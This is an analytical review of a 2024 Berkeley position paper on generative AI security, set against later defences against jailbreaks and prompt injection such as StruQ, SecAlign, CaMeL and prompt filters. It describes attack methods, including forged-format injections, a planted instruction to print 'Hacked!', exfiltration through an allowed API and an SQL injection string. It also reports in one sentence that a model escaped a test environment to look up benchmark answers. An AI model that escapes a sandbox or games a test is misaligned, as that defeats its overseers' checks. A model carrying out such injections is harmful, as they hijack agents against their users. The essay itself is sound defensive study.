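# "Generative AI Security: Challenges and Countermeasures" by Zhu, Mu, Jiao and Wagner (2024)

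## The paper and its argument

Generative AI refers to machine-learning models that produce text, code, images or other content. In February 2024, four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, posted *Generative AI Security*, a short position paper on how to secure these models and the software that relies on them. Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2024) argue that the models bring problems that neither earlier work on machine learning nor ordinary computer security adequately answers. They propose six research directions: filters around a model, defences inside it, rules for particular applications, watermarks, regulation, and continuous tracking of threats. They ran no experiments and instead cite other people's evidence, much of it from 2023.

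Barrett, Boyd and colleagues had already reported on a Google workshop about the use of generative AI for good and for harm in *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (2023), a monograph with more than twenty authors. The Berkeley paper is a smaller work that adds a simple way of sorting security problems by the model's role: the model can be a target that people attack, a fool on which people wrongly rely, or a tool that attackers use.

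### Authors, funding and history

The paper grew out of *GenAI Requires New, Intelligent Defenses*, an article that Zhu and Jiao (2023) wrote with David Wagner for the security news site Dark Reading, published on 20 November 2023. The article already contained the main argument, that attacks on generative AI look more like scams and con games than like technical attacks on code, so a defence has to be about as intelligent as the model it protects. Norman Mu joined the three for the longer version, which repeats some passages almost word for word, including the remark that society has had thousands of years to learn to deal with scammers and only a few to learn to protect generative AI.

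The earlier article rated defences inside a model as more comprehensive than filters around it, and better against new attacks. The paper suggests more cautiously that the two together might be stronger than either alone. It also adds watermarks and regulation. A revision in October 2024 added a sentence on the list of LLM risks from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that catalogues common software weaknesses) and little else. The argument therefore essentially dates from the winter of 2023–24, about a year after ChatGPT appeared.

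Banghua Zhu was then a doctoral student at Berkeley, working on generative AI and on training models with human feedback. Jiantao Jiao, an assistant professor, was one of his two advisers. Zhu has since taken a post at the University of Washington, starting in autumn 2025, according to his UW ECE faculty page. Wagner is the group's security specialist. He co-wrote a prize-winning 2018 paper that broke a series of defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. That experience is probably one reason the group expects little of any single defence.

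The acknowledgements list funding from the US National Science Foundation, the Department of Homeland Security, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the C3.ai Digital Transformation Institute, and from OpenAI, Google and IBM, which all sell generative AI.

Jiao also had a business in a neighbouring field. On 28 September 2023, less than eight weeks before the Dark Reading article, Nexusflow announced a seed round of $10.6 million and named its founders as Jiao, his Berkeley colleague Kurt Keutzer and Jian Zhang, a former machine-learning director at the chip company SambaNova. Ionut Arghire of SecurityWeek quoted Jiao as the company's chief executive. Zhu's profile on the model-sharing site Hugging Face also lists Nexusflow among his organisations. The biographies under the Dark Reading article do not mention the company.

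How much this matters depends on what the company sold. SiliconANGLE's *Generative AI cybersecurity startup Nexusflow raises $10.6M* (2023) described a firm that used generative AI to get more out of existing security products and to improve security operations, whereas the paper is mostly about securing AI itself. Still, an article that recommended "using GenAI to protect GenAI" could have disclosed that one of its authors ran a generative AI security company.

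### How the systems work

Most of the paper concerns large language models (LLMs). An LLM learns from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that store what it learns. A developer can then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines certain requests. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer.

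Few businesses that use an LLM have its weights. The rest have black-box access, meaning they send text to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic and get text back without seeing how the model produced it. They build applications on top of the model, typically by putting their own instructions before the user's input. If they also connect the model to tools and outside data, so that it can search the web, read email or run code, the result is an agent.

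Most importantly, the developer's instructions, the user's question and any document the application fetches all reach the model in a single stream of text. Nothing in that stream reliably distinguishes commands from other text.

### Target

A jailbreak is an attack in which a user tries to get around the provider's rules. For example, if the provider has trained the model to refuse to explain how to make a weapon, the user looks for a prompt that gets the explanation anyway. Role-play and elaborate cover stories were the familiar methods in 2023.

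Prompt injection has a different attacker and victim. A third party hides instructions in data that the model will read, and the model follows them instead of the developer's or the user's. The paper's example is Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which read web pages to answer questions about them. Anyone who controlled a page could put instructions in its text. When a user asked about that page, the model would read the hidden instructions with the rest of the text and might follow them. The victim is the user, who may never see the instructions.

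The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection is easy to miss. The Dark Reading article defined prompt injection as malicious data or instructions inside ordinary prompts, and compared it to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects a name. The mechanism is similar, since in both cases the system treats data as a command, but the comparison leaves out who is attacking whom, which determines who can do something about it. A provider can ban a user who keeps trying jailbreaks, but when the attack comes from a web page, it cannot ban whoever wrote the page, and banning the user who visited it would punish the victim.

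Zhu and colleagues advise developers to accept for now that defences will be imperfect. They compare the problem to computer vision, where years of work on adversarial examples had produced no universal protection, and they expect none soon for jailbreaks or prompt injection. They also ask researchers to put work on defences ahead of the search for new attacks. This second request is slightly at odds with Wagner's own career, because the field learned that its defences did not work through attacks like those he published. It makes more sense as a complaint about proportion, since by early 2024 researchers learned little new from another clever jailbreak.

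The paper's most practical advice is to keep models away from high-sensitivity actions, such as spending money. If attackers will sometimes get control of what a model does, the damage depends on what the application lets the model do. A sentence hidden in a page can, at worst, produce a false summary if the assistant can only summarise, but the same sentence can empty an account if the assistant also has a payment card.

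A rule that removes every consequential action also makes agents much less useful, since people want them largely because they act. One compromise is to let the model propose such an action and have the user approve it. Zhu and colleagues raise this possibility as an open problem, suggesting that a second model might work out which limits suit a given request and ask for the user's consent where needed. They cite 2012 work, co-authored by Wagner, on how software should ask for permission. If a system asks too often, people learn to click yes without reading, so consent helps only if the requests are few and clear.

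### Fool

A model can also harm security without an attacker, when people trust it with something they shouldn't. Zhu and colleagues consider two main cases, secrets and code.

The first risk in the paper is that models leak secrets. A model fine-tuned on a company's internal documents may later reproduce parts of them, including personal details or the access tokens that let one program log in to another. The paper cites work by Milad Nasr and colleagues, who extracted training data from production language models at scale. Testing for such leaks in advance is of limited use, because nobody can try every prompt a user might type. The paper's advice to developers is therefore to assume that someone can induce the model to reveal whatever it was trained on.

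Following this rule settles many design questions. If all of a firm's staff will use a model, the firm should train it only on what every member of staff may see. If the public will use it, the firm should train it only on what it would be willing to publish. To keep salaries confidential, for example, the firm should leave them out of the training data rather than rely on instructing the model not to reveal them.

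Encryption does not stop a model from leaking its training data. It protects data from people who lack the key while the data sits on a disk or crosses a network. But a model learns nothing useful from encrypted text, so the firm has to decrypt the data for training. Part of it then ends up in the weights, and the model can repeat it in an ordinary answer to any user who asks in the right way.

Masking the sensitive parts before training does somewhat better, but it has two weaknesses that Zhu and Jiao had described in the Dark Reading article. Someone must first decide which data is sensitive, which is hard in a large set of documents. And facts depend on one another, so the remaining text may reveal what was masked. If a medical file omits the patient's name but keeps the birth date, village and employer, the name is often easy to recover. The paper cites researchers who made the same point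 long before LLMs, in work on re-identifying people in supposedly anonymous data.

Programmers can also misplace their trust in generated code. Tools such as GitHub Copilot write working programs on request, but a program can do everything the programmer asked and still contain a vulnerability. The programmer did not write the code and may not read it closely. Zhu and colleagues point to studies of security weaknesses in Copilot's output, including one that tested whether the tool was as bad as human programmers at introducing vulnerabilities. That is the right comparison, since human code is full of them too. The 2023 article also expressed hope that generative AI would eventually help developers write safer code, which is compatible with the argument. The worry is that programmers will accept code without checking it, and it grows with the share of code that models write.

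Models have become more reliable since, but the worry still applies. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run its weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the share of false claims on the company's stress test for factual mistakes was 8.3%, compared with 23.4% for the model's predecessor. The test was meant to be hard, and it measured facts, not code. Still, a drop in the error rate from about one in four to one in twelve may make misplaced trust more likely, because people stop checking a source that is usually right.

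### Tool

In the third role, a criminal uses the model and it works as intended. Zhu and colleagues list phishing messages, fake images and other fake media, and malware. Phishing is the simplest case. Fraudulent e-mails used to be clumsy unless someone put a lot of effort into them, but a language model can write careful ones with little effort. For malware, the paper cites several early trials with ChatGPT, including one whose title refers to creating malware in less than five minutes.

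The defences from the other two roles offer little against this kind of misuse. Refusals help somewhat while a company runs the model on its own machines. Once the weights are public, users can fine-tune the refusals away, and the company cannot recall downloaded copies. One suggestion in the paper is to filter harmful material out of the training data, so that the model never acquires the harmful skill and a jailbreak that gets past its refusals cannot bring it out.

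Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from both the model's training text and the practice environments used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), while trying to keep general coding skill. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It then compared the model with a similar version trained without this filtering, on an in-house test in which a model must find and exploit flaws in real software.

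| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (rival open model) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the filtering | 90.5% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. The most likely explanation is that finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill as writing and repairing one, and Moonshot wanted to keep that skill. Constantin puts the released model within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. The ability to hack seems much harder to separate from the ability to program than material about hacking is to remove from a training set.

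It is unclear whether a cut of this size protects anyone. By Moonshot's own count, an attacker could already get a better hacking model from DeepSeek, so the filtering kept Kimi K3.1 Pro from becoming the best hacking model among the open models compared but did not put the capability out of reach. The filtering also makes the model less useful to defenders who need to find vulnerabilities. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old and neglected systems, and Baptista notes that the test covers finding vulnerabilities as well as exploiting them. Data filtering, suggested in 2024, has therefore turned out to be feasible but weak, at least where the dangerous skill is so close to a valuable one.

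### What is new compared with earlier machine learning

Researchers had studied attacks on machine learning for years before ChatGPT. Zhu and colleagues give four reasons why generative AI is a different problem.

The threats from generative AI are emergent. A spam filter only sorts messages into two groups, so its designers can list the ways it may go wrong. Nobody has such a list for an LLM, because some of its abilities are discovered only after training, sometimes in use. In August 2026, for example, Kimi K3 escaped from a closed test environment and went online to find the answers to the benchmark.

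Generative AI has a wider attack surface because attackers can reach a model through its training data, much of which comes from the open web, and through the documents and messages it reads when in use. The paper cites work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showing that it is practical to poison web-scale training sets by planting material that changes how a model behaves. It also cites an attack in which poisoned human feedback leaves a hidden jailbreak in the finished model.

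Deep integration is another risk, because developers connect LLMs directly to mailboxes, files, plug-ins and payment systems. An assistant that can both read incoming mail and send replies gives a stranger who emails it a way to reach everything in the mailbox. By contrast, when an image classifier produces a wrong label, another program or person usually decides what to do with it.

The last difference is economic value. Companies use generative AI for more valuable tasks than they gave to most earlier models, so attackers have more reason to target it. An attacker can make money by taking control of an agent that handles invoices, but not by making a vision model mistake a turtle for a rifle.

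Of these reasons, the economic one is the weakest contrast with the past, since spam filters and fraud detectors also use machine learning and have faced well-paid opponents for decades. Poisoning also predates LLMs. Deep integration is the strongest reason, because it turns a wrong output into a wrong action. It also makes the other differences worse, since an unforeseen ability or a planted sentence matters far more in a system that can act. The advice about high-sensitivity actions addresses this problem, and a reader could accept it while doubting the other reasons.

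### Reception

The paper seems to have had a modest readership among researchers, though the evidence is thin. A literature database at the Technical University of Munich lists three citations for it, but that count is undated and probably too low by now.

*SecGenAI*, one of the works that did take up the paper, uses it heavily. In it, Haryanto, Lomempow and colleagues (2024), from RMIT University and the company ZipThought in Melbourne, set out a security framework for Australian organisations that run generative AI on cloud services. *SecGenAI* opens with a table of new challenges: jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leakage, insecure code and use by threat actors. Zhu and colleagues cover the same challenges under target, fool and tool, though the table does not use those names. Another table, on where traditional countermeasures fall short, credits Zhu and colleagues together with a survey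 by Yifan Yao and others. Four of its five rows are the four differences described above. Zhu and colleagues used them to contrast generative AI with earlier machine learning, but the table presents them as shortcomings of conventional security.

Haryanto and colleagues depart further from their source in their recommendations. Their framework centres on retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application looks up relevant documents in a database and passes them to the model with the user's question. This fits the Berkeley rule on secrets well, because confidential files stay out of the model's weights and the database can check the user's permissions before releasing anything. But it also creates more openings for prompt injection, because any retrieved document may contain instructions. Haryanto and colleagues rely on vetted sources to reduce that danger and concede that such systems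 remain open to injection. They also recommend encrypting the database and the traffic to and from it. Encryption protects the data if a thief copies the disk, but it doesn't stop a model from repeating a decrypted document to the wrong person.

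## Do classical security methods carry over?

Zhu and colleagues review the standard tools of computer security and expect most of them to fit generative AI badly, because these tools depend on systems being modular and predictable. Engineers who can predict exactly what swapping one component will change can also predict what a permission or a firewall will prevent. An LLM has no components that can be swapped this way. Attacks on LLMs also resemble scams and other social engineering.

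Later work has seriously tested two of the paper's claims. One is that parameterized queries, the standard defense against SQL injection, do not carry over to LLMs. The other is that it will typically be "difficult or impossible" to limit what data an LLM can access or what it can do. Wagner has helped build systems relevant to both claims.

### Parameterized queries

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their orders by surname, and the program pastes whatever the visitor types into a command. An ordinary visitor produces this:

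`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = 'Smith'`

A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` produces this:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The visitor's quotation mark ends the name early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns everybody's orders.

With a parameterized query, the program first sends the command with a placeholder for the name, `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = ?`, and supplies the name separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it reads the name, so nothing the visitor types can alter the command. If the visitor types `x' OR '1'='1`, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds nobody.

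Zhu and colleagues give two reasons why parameterized queries do not carry over to LLMs. First, the developer has to specify precisely which part of the input is code and which is data, and with an LLM that is sometimes impossible. In few-shot prompting, for instance, a developer shows the model a few film reviews marked positive or negative and lets it infer the task. The reviews are data, but they also function as a program. Second, parameterized queries restrict an application to commands written in advance, which would take away the flexibility that makes LLMs useful.

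Earlier the same month, however, Wagner and three other Berkeley researchers had posted a defence based on this analogy. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes prompt injection as one of many attacks on systems that send commands and data through the same channel. Early payphones signalled the end of a call with a 2600 Hz tone on the voice line, so a caller with the right toy whistle could phone for free. Telephone companies eventually fixed this by separating the channels. StruQ tries to do the same for an LLM by giving it the developer's prompt and the outside data as separate inputs.

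An ordinary program, the front-end, joins the developer's instructions and the data with reserved separators that have their own entries in the model's vocabulary. It repeatedly deletes any copies of the separators from the data until none is left. The deletion is meant to stop one of the best attacks, which forges the format. The attacker ends the data with a fake answer, as if the model had finished its task, and then adds a new instruction laid out like one of the developer's. On an undefended Llama model with 7 billion weights, this attack worked 96% of the time.

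The separators work only if the model has been trained to follow them, so the second half of StruQ is training. Chen and colleagues started with a standard dataset of instructions, with their data and answers, and left half of it unchanged. In the other half, wherever an instruction came with data, they inserted a second instruction into that data, sometimes after a fake answer. The target output was always the answer to the developer's instruction, so the model learned to ignore the inserted one.

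To test the result, they planted an instruction to print "Hacked!" in 208 examples and measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model obeyed. On Llama, the rate fell below 2% for every hand-written attack, with no measurable loss in the quality of normal answers. Two automated attacks did better. One uses a second language model to rewrite the injection about a hundred times, and its success rate fell from 97% to 9%. The other uses the target's own weights to search for an effective string of characters, and its success rate fell only from 97% to 58%. That search takes a lot of computation, and an attacker who lacks the weights cannot run it directly. Still, a defense against SQL injection would not be considered a solution if a determined attacker got through more than half the time.

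The two papers conflict less than they seem to. The objection about flexibility doesn't apply to StruQ, because the developer can write any instruction and the format fixes only where it goes. StruQ does need a clear line between code and data, so it suits programs that call a model with a known task and a separate document. Chen and colleagues exclude open-ended chatbots, whose users are unlikely to mark which of their sentences are instructions. The bigger problem is that StruQ can't guarantee the separation as a database does. A database enforces it with a parser, whereas StruQ enforces only the separators that way and relies on what the model has learned for the rest.

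The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has since based its advice on that difference. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of 8 December 2025 by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be fixed completely. An LLM only predicts the next piece of text, and neither training nor marking builds a distinction between "instruction" and "data" into that process. The post prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Designers can normally fix such a program, but the post advises them to assume that an LLM will remain confusable and to limit the harm this can cause.

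A study by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which the software developer Simon Willison described in June 2026, supports this view. It found that models judge where a text comes from partly by its style, even when the separators contradict it. Database parsers have no comparable weakness. Injected text that imitated a model's private reasoning succeeded 61% of the time on average, but only 10% after the researchers reworded it to remove that style while keeping its meaning.

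### Training the separation, and patching a model

The line of work that began with StruQ has continued, with much better results on agents. Its second stage, SecAlign, shows the model the wrong answer as well as the right one. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, which they revised in September 2026, keep its training objective, which is to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big), \quad \text{where } r(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

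Here *x* is an input with an injection in its data, *y<sub>w</sub>* is the answer to the user's real request, and *y<sub>l</sub>* is the answer the attacker wants. The model in training gives an answer probability π<sub>θ</sub> and the original model gives it probability π<sub>ref</sub>, so *r* is positive when training has made the answer more likely. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how close training keeps the model to the original. The loss falls as the model favours *y<sub>w</sub>* over *y<sub>l</sub>* more strongly than the original model does.

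They tested the result on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings, where some of the tool outputs the agent reads contain injections. With Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, the training cut attack success from 26.7% to 2.2%. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 89.7% to 87.6%.

This training is in effect a security patch, so it also tests Zhu and colleagues' argument that a model's knowledge and abilities are so entangled in its weights that it is hard to correct one behaviour without disturbing others. When Chen and colleagues applied the original SecAlign to the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, the model's utility on AgentDojo's agentic tasks fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's developers had earlier reported a negligible loss of utility, which appeared to refute the argument.

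One cause of the low utility was that SecAlign had put the planted instruction at the end of the data in every training example, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction is often the user's own. When asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, the model returned an empty answer. Chen and colleagues then put about half of the injections at the start of the data instead. They were already using the model's own answers as training targets, and with that improvement in place, moving the injections raised utility from 15.5% to 84.5%. Attack success rose only from 0% to 1.9%.

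This evidence supports the claim about patching fairly well. A detail of the training examples determined whether the agent would answer its user at all, and the patch's developers missed the problem because they tested on smaller models and simpler tasks. Even the repaired version had an unplanned side effect. With it, Llama-3.3-70B scored about 25 points higher on AgentDojo than the undefended model, apparently because it no longer tended to loop or make no usable tool call, though Chen and colleagues cannot fully explain why. The other three models they tried on AgentDojo each lost one or two points. Side effects are therefore hard to predict, but developers can find and remove them if they test for them.

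A benchmark can also make a patch look better than it is. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on tasks whose next steps depend on what the agent finds along the way. Under attack, Meta-SecAlign completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo but only 53.4% on AgentDyn. Of the attacks optimised against the 70-billion-parameter version, 47.1% still succeeded, so Chen and colleagues write that prompt injection "is not solved".

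### Access control

Access control gives each user or program only the permissions it needs. Zhu and colleagues can imagine using it around an LLM, for example to let the model retrieve only documents the current user may see. But they think it is hard to decide in advance which data and tools a task will need, because people can ask an assistant for anything. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the same tension as a general trade-off, in which giving an agent more freedom to choose its sources, tools and order of work also gives attackers more ways in.

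The system can wait for the user's request and still fix the permissions in advance, before the agent reads anything untrusted. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, works this way. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain that it builds on Willison's idea of dividing an agent between two models. A privileged model writes a plan from the user's request and never sees untrusted data, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools.

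Suppose a user writes: "Send Bob the document he asked for at our last meeting. His address is in the notes." The privileged model turns this into a short program, roughly as follows:

```
notes    = find_file("last meeting notes")
address  = quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", notes)
title    = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
document = find_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
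```

Suppose an outsider adds a line to the notes telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads this line can also send email. In CaMeL, the program already exists and contains no step that forwards an inbox. Even if the line misleads the quarantined model, that model can only return a wrong value for `address` or `title`.

A wrong value can still do harm. If the outsider writes that Bob's address has changed, the plan runs as intended and sends the document to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, as the follow-up *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks these labels and allows or refuses the call. A policy for email might require every recipient to be a permitted reader of the attachment. The outsider is not one, so the policy would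 refuse to send the document. But it would also block a legitimate email to a new client, and it would allow an email to the wrong colleague if the notes named one who was a permitted reader.

In a test with GPT-4.1, CaMeL came close to the security it was designed to provide, cutting attack success on AgentDojo from 62.5% to 0.2% (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, *RATION*, 2026). Sources disagree about how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it has "comparable task performance", but Du and colleagues found that utility fell from 86.0% to 42.5%.

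Du and colleagues were promoting a rival defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's own designers, measured a smaller loss on a different benchmark, an average of 21.6 points over five models and 13.4 points for the two strongest. They had switched the policies off, which probably reduced the loss. Part of the loss occurs because the privileged model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of that output.

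They also found a gap in the protection. When several CaMeL agents work together, one may paste untrusted text into a message to another, which then treats the whole message as a trusted request. In their demonstration, an instruction hidden in a database of job applicants passed harmlessly through two agents, then led a third to email the applicants' details to an outsider. Their remedy splits each message between agents into a fixed instruction and sealed values that the receiving planner cannot read. This is very nearly a parameterized query, and this time an interpreter enforces the separation. The average attack success rate in their tests was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and zero with the new message format.

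Wagner's group has taken another approach in *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that a plan made at the start works badly for tasks like fixing a bug, because a programmer has to look, try something and look again. In its design, a Safe Agent can act but cannot see untrusted material. An Explore Agent sees everything, tracks the Safe Agent's progress, and sends it hints of at most 100 or 200 characters. The design assumes that a useful hint can be very short, while an injection that fools a current model usually has to be long. A detector also screens each hint.

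On 232 software bugs whose descriptions contained injections, an undefended agent using GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs and obeyed 97.0% of the attacks. When the two halves of the agent could not communicate, it obeyed no attacks but also fixed no bugs. Twin Agent fixed 62.5% and obeyed no attacks, at about twice the running cost. An attack designed with knowledge of the system succeeded in 11 of the 232 cases, or 4.7%. Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, so Twin Agent trades some of CaMeL's certainty for the ability to change its plan during a task.

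How much it gets back depends on who measures. Du and colleagues ran both systems, alongside their own RATION, on AgentDojo and on the more open-ended AgentDyn:

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeding | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 62.5% | 68.3% | 53.7% |
| CaMeL | 42.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Twin Agent | 51.4% | 0.7% | 13.3% | 0.3% |
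| RATION | 83.6% | 0.0% | 63.3% | 1.4% |

The AgentDyn columns are the best evidence for the Berkeley paper's pessimism. When tasks are open-ended, the two systems that keep untrusted content away from the model making the decisions stop nearly every attack, but they also prevent almost all of the work from getting done. "Difficult or impossible" describes these tasks quite well, though it was too strong for requests that already imply their steps, like the email to Bob.

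RATION may solve this problem with a fairly traditional form of access control that sets new permissions for each task. A model reads only the user's request and turns it into limits, such as a permitted recipient or a maximum payment. Logs of similar tasks supply further limits, such as a maximum number of tool calls, and an ordinary program enforces them all. However, the test conditions favored RATION because the logs came from other tasks in the same benchmark. On a broader benchmark covering 14 fields of work, 16.5% of attacks still succeeded.

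### Sandboxing

A sandbox isolates a program so that it cannot damage anything outside the sandbox. Zhu and colleagues compare LLM assistants to Adobe Flash, which had so many connections to other software that nobody could isolate it without making it less useful. They expect the same problem with a chatbot that has web access and plugins.

Sandboxes have nevertheless become standard advice for coding agents, which can do much of their work on a copy of a project. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that he said worked 80% of the time despite a built-in safeguard that uses a model to vet each action. The agent downloaded an archive, and its own code then ran a malicious file from the archive. According to Willison, Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a container or virtual machine, restricting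 their network connections, monitoring them, and keeping home directories, login keys and cloud credentials out of their reach. The attack was arguably not a prompt injection, since the model followed no hidden instruction, but a sandbox still limits the damage because it does not depend on recognising the attack.

Attackers can still exploit the connections an agent needs to do its work. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, allowed outgoing traffic only to a list of approved sites, which included Anthropic's interface for developers. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor showed that an injection could supply the attacker's access key for that interface and have the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account. Two months later PromptArmor described a similar flaw in a Snowflake agent, which ran certain harmless-looking commands without approval and did not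 check whether they contained other commands.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available on personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing connections more severely. Injections can still reach the model, but the mode makes it harder for them to send private data out. Willison approves because the mode blocks connections with fixed rules, which an attacker cannot override with persuasive text. Users have to turn the mode on themselves. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, recommends it to people at elevated risk and says that it reduces functionality somewhat, as the comparison with Flash would suggest.

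## Filtering a model's inputs and outputs

### Fixed rules and signatures

The simplest filters follow fixed rules, such as blocking any input that contains a phrase from a list. Antivirus software similarly checks files for signatures, which are known characteristics of existing malware. Zhu and colleagues expect both methods to work badly for generative AI, because people can phrase an attack in too many ways. Many jailbreaks still work when translated or written with garbled spelling, and the new version no longer matches the list. Stricter rules would catch more variants but also block more harmless text.

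Later tests support this for rules. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports testing a detector on 8,276 injections from three public collections that were not used to design it. Pattern matching detected at most 35% to 45% of subtle injections hidden in outside data. Such rules may stop careless attackers, but anyone who can try a few times will probably get through.

Later evidence supports the comparison with antivirus, but in a different way from the one the paper suggests. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, a study from Wagner's group, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Detectors therefore go out of date, as virus signatures do, but this one went out of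 date quite slowly.

Part of the reason is that most people copy jailbreaks instead of inventing them. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks in the dataset come from 76 templates on one website, each combined with many harmful requests. This repetition makes the jailbreaks easier to detect. The detector was also a fine-tuned language model with 3 billion weights, so it could learn more than a list of phrases. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers would not try to evade it.

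### The AI firewall

Zhu and colleagues instead propose a filter with some intelligence, which they call an AI firewall. It needs only black-box access, so a company that rents a model can use one. A moderation model screens each request before it reaches the main model and can block or rewrite it. It then checks the answer against the provider's policies before the user sees it. The firewall can also record each user's requests, because several questions that look harmless separately may together show what the user is trying to do. Its operators can retrain it as they discover new attacks.

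The paper's example is the image generator DALL-E 3. Users describe the picture they want to ChatGPT, which writes the prompt for DALL-E 3 and enforces the rules on what it may draw. This works well partly because ChatGPT understands language much better than DALL-E 3 does, so a trick that would fool the image model is less likely to fool the filter. The most capable language models are hard to protect this way because their developers have no more capable model to use as a filter.

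Anthropic built a system much like this for its own models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier that checks inputs and another that checks the output as the model writes it. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. When a new threat appears, it can change the list and generate more examples.

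Judging inputs and outputs separately can miss harmful answers that look harmless without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. Anthropic paid outsiders to try to get past the classifiers. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000 on the new one. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run.

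Attacks spread over several messages remain harder to catch. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested filters meant to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a filter, missed 8.6% of short malicious prompts but 13.5% of conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns.

Learning from new attacks has worked better. Each week, Piet and colleagues retrained their detector on the latest inputs, treating its own labels as correct. With the false alarm rate held at 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, which was as good as retraining on human labels. The method works only while new jailbreaks resemble old ones, because a detector that doesn't recognise an attack will label it harmless and be retrained on that error.

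To catch unfamiliar attacks, they built a second system that tests what a prompt does. If the model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it came with and tries it on ten other harmful requests. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system counts it as a reusable jailbreak. This method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks even when allowed a 1% false alarm rate, so it is a worse everyday filter than the retrained detector. But it found some attacks that the retrained detector missed, which makes it useful for alerting human analysts.

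### Base rates

A filter that classifies 99% of inputs correctly can still be wrong about almost everything it flags. Suppose a filter receives a million inputs, 100 of which are attacks, and it flags 99% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless inputs. It will catch 99 attacks but also flag about 10,000 harmless inputs, so only about one flag in a hundred will be correct. If the provider blocks every flagged input, it will reject all of those legitimate requests.

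The false-alarm rate therefore matters at least as much as the detection rate. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025), also from Wagner's group, fixed the false-alarm rate first and then measured how many prompt injections its detector caught. The detector caught 94.8% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only 65.3% at 0.1%. The best earlier detector in the study caught 9.4% at the lower rate. In the example above, PromptShield's detector at the lower rate would catch 65 attacks, miss 35 and still flag about 1,000 harmless inputs.

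These figures may slightly overstate the detector's performance, because Jacob and colleagues set its threshold on the same data they used to test it, which they say was a mistake. They also left out injections that attackers optimise by computer. On the other hand, their test included ordinary chatbot conversations, which earlier detectors often mistook for attacks. A provider that filters all its traffic will see many such conversations and hardly any injections, since users have little reason to attack themselves.

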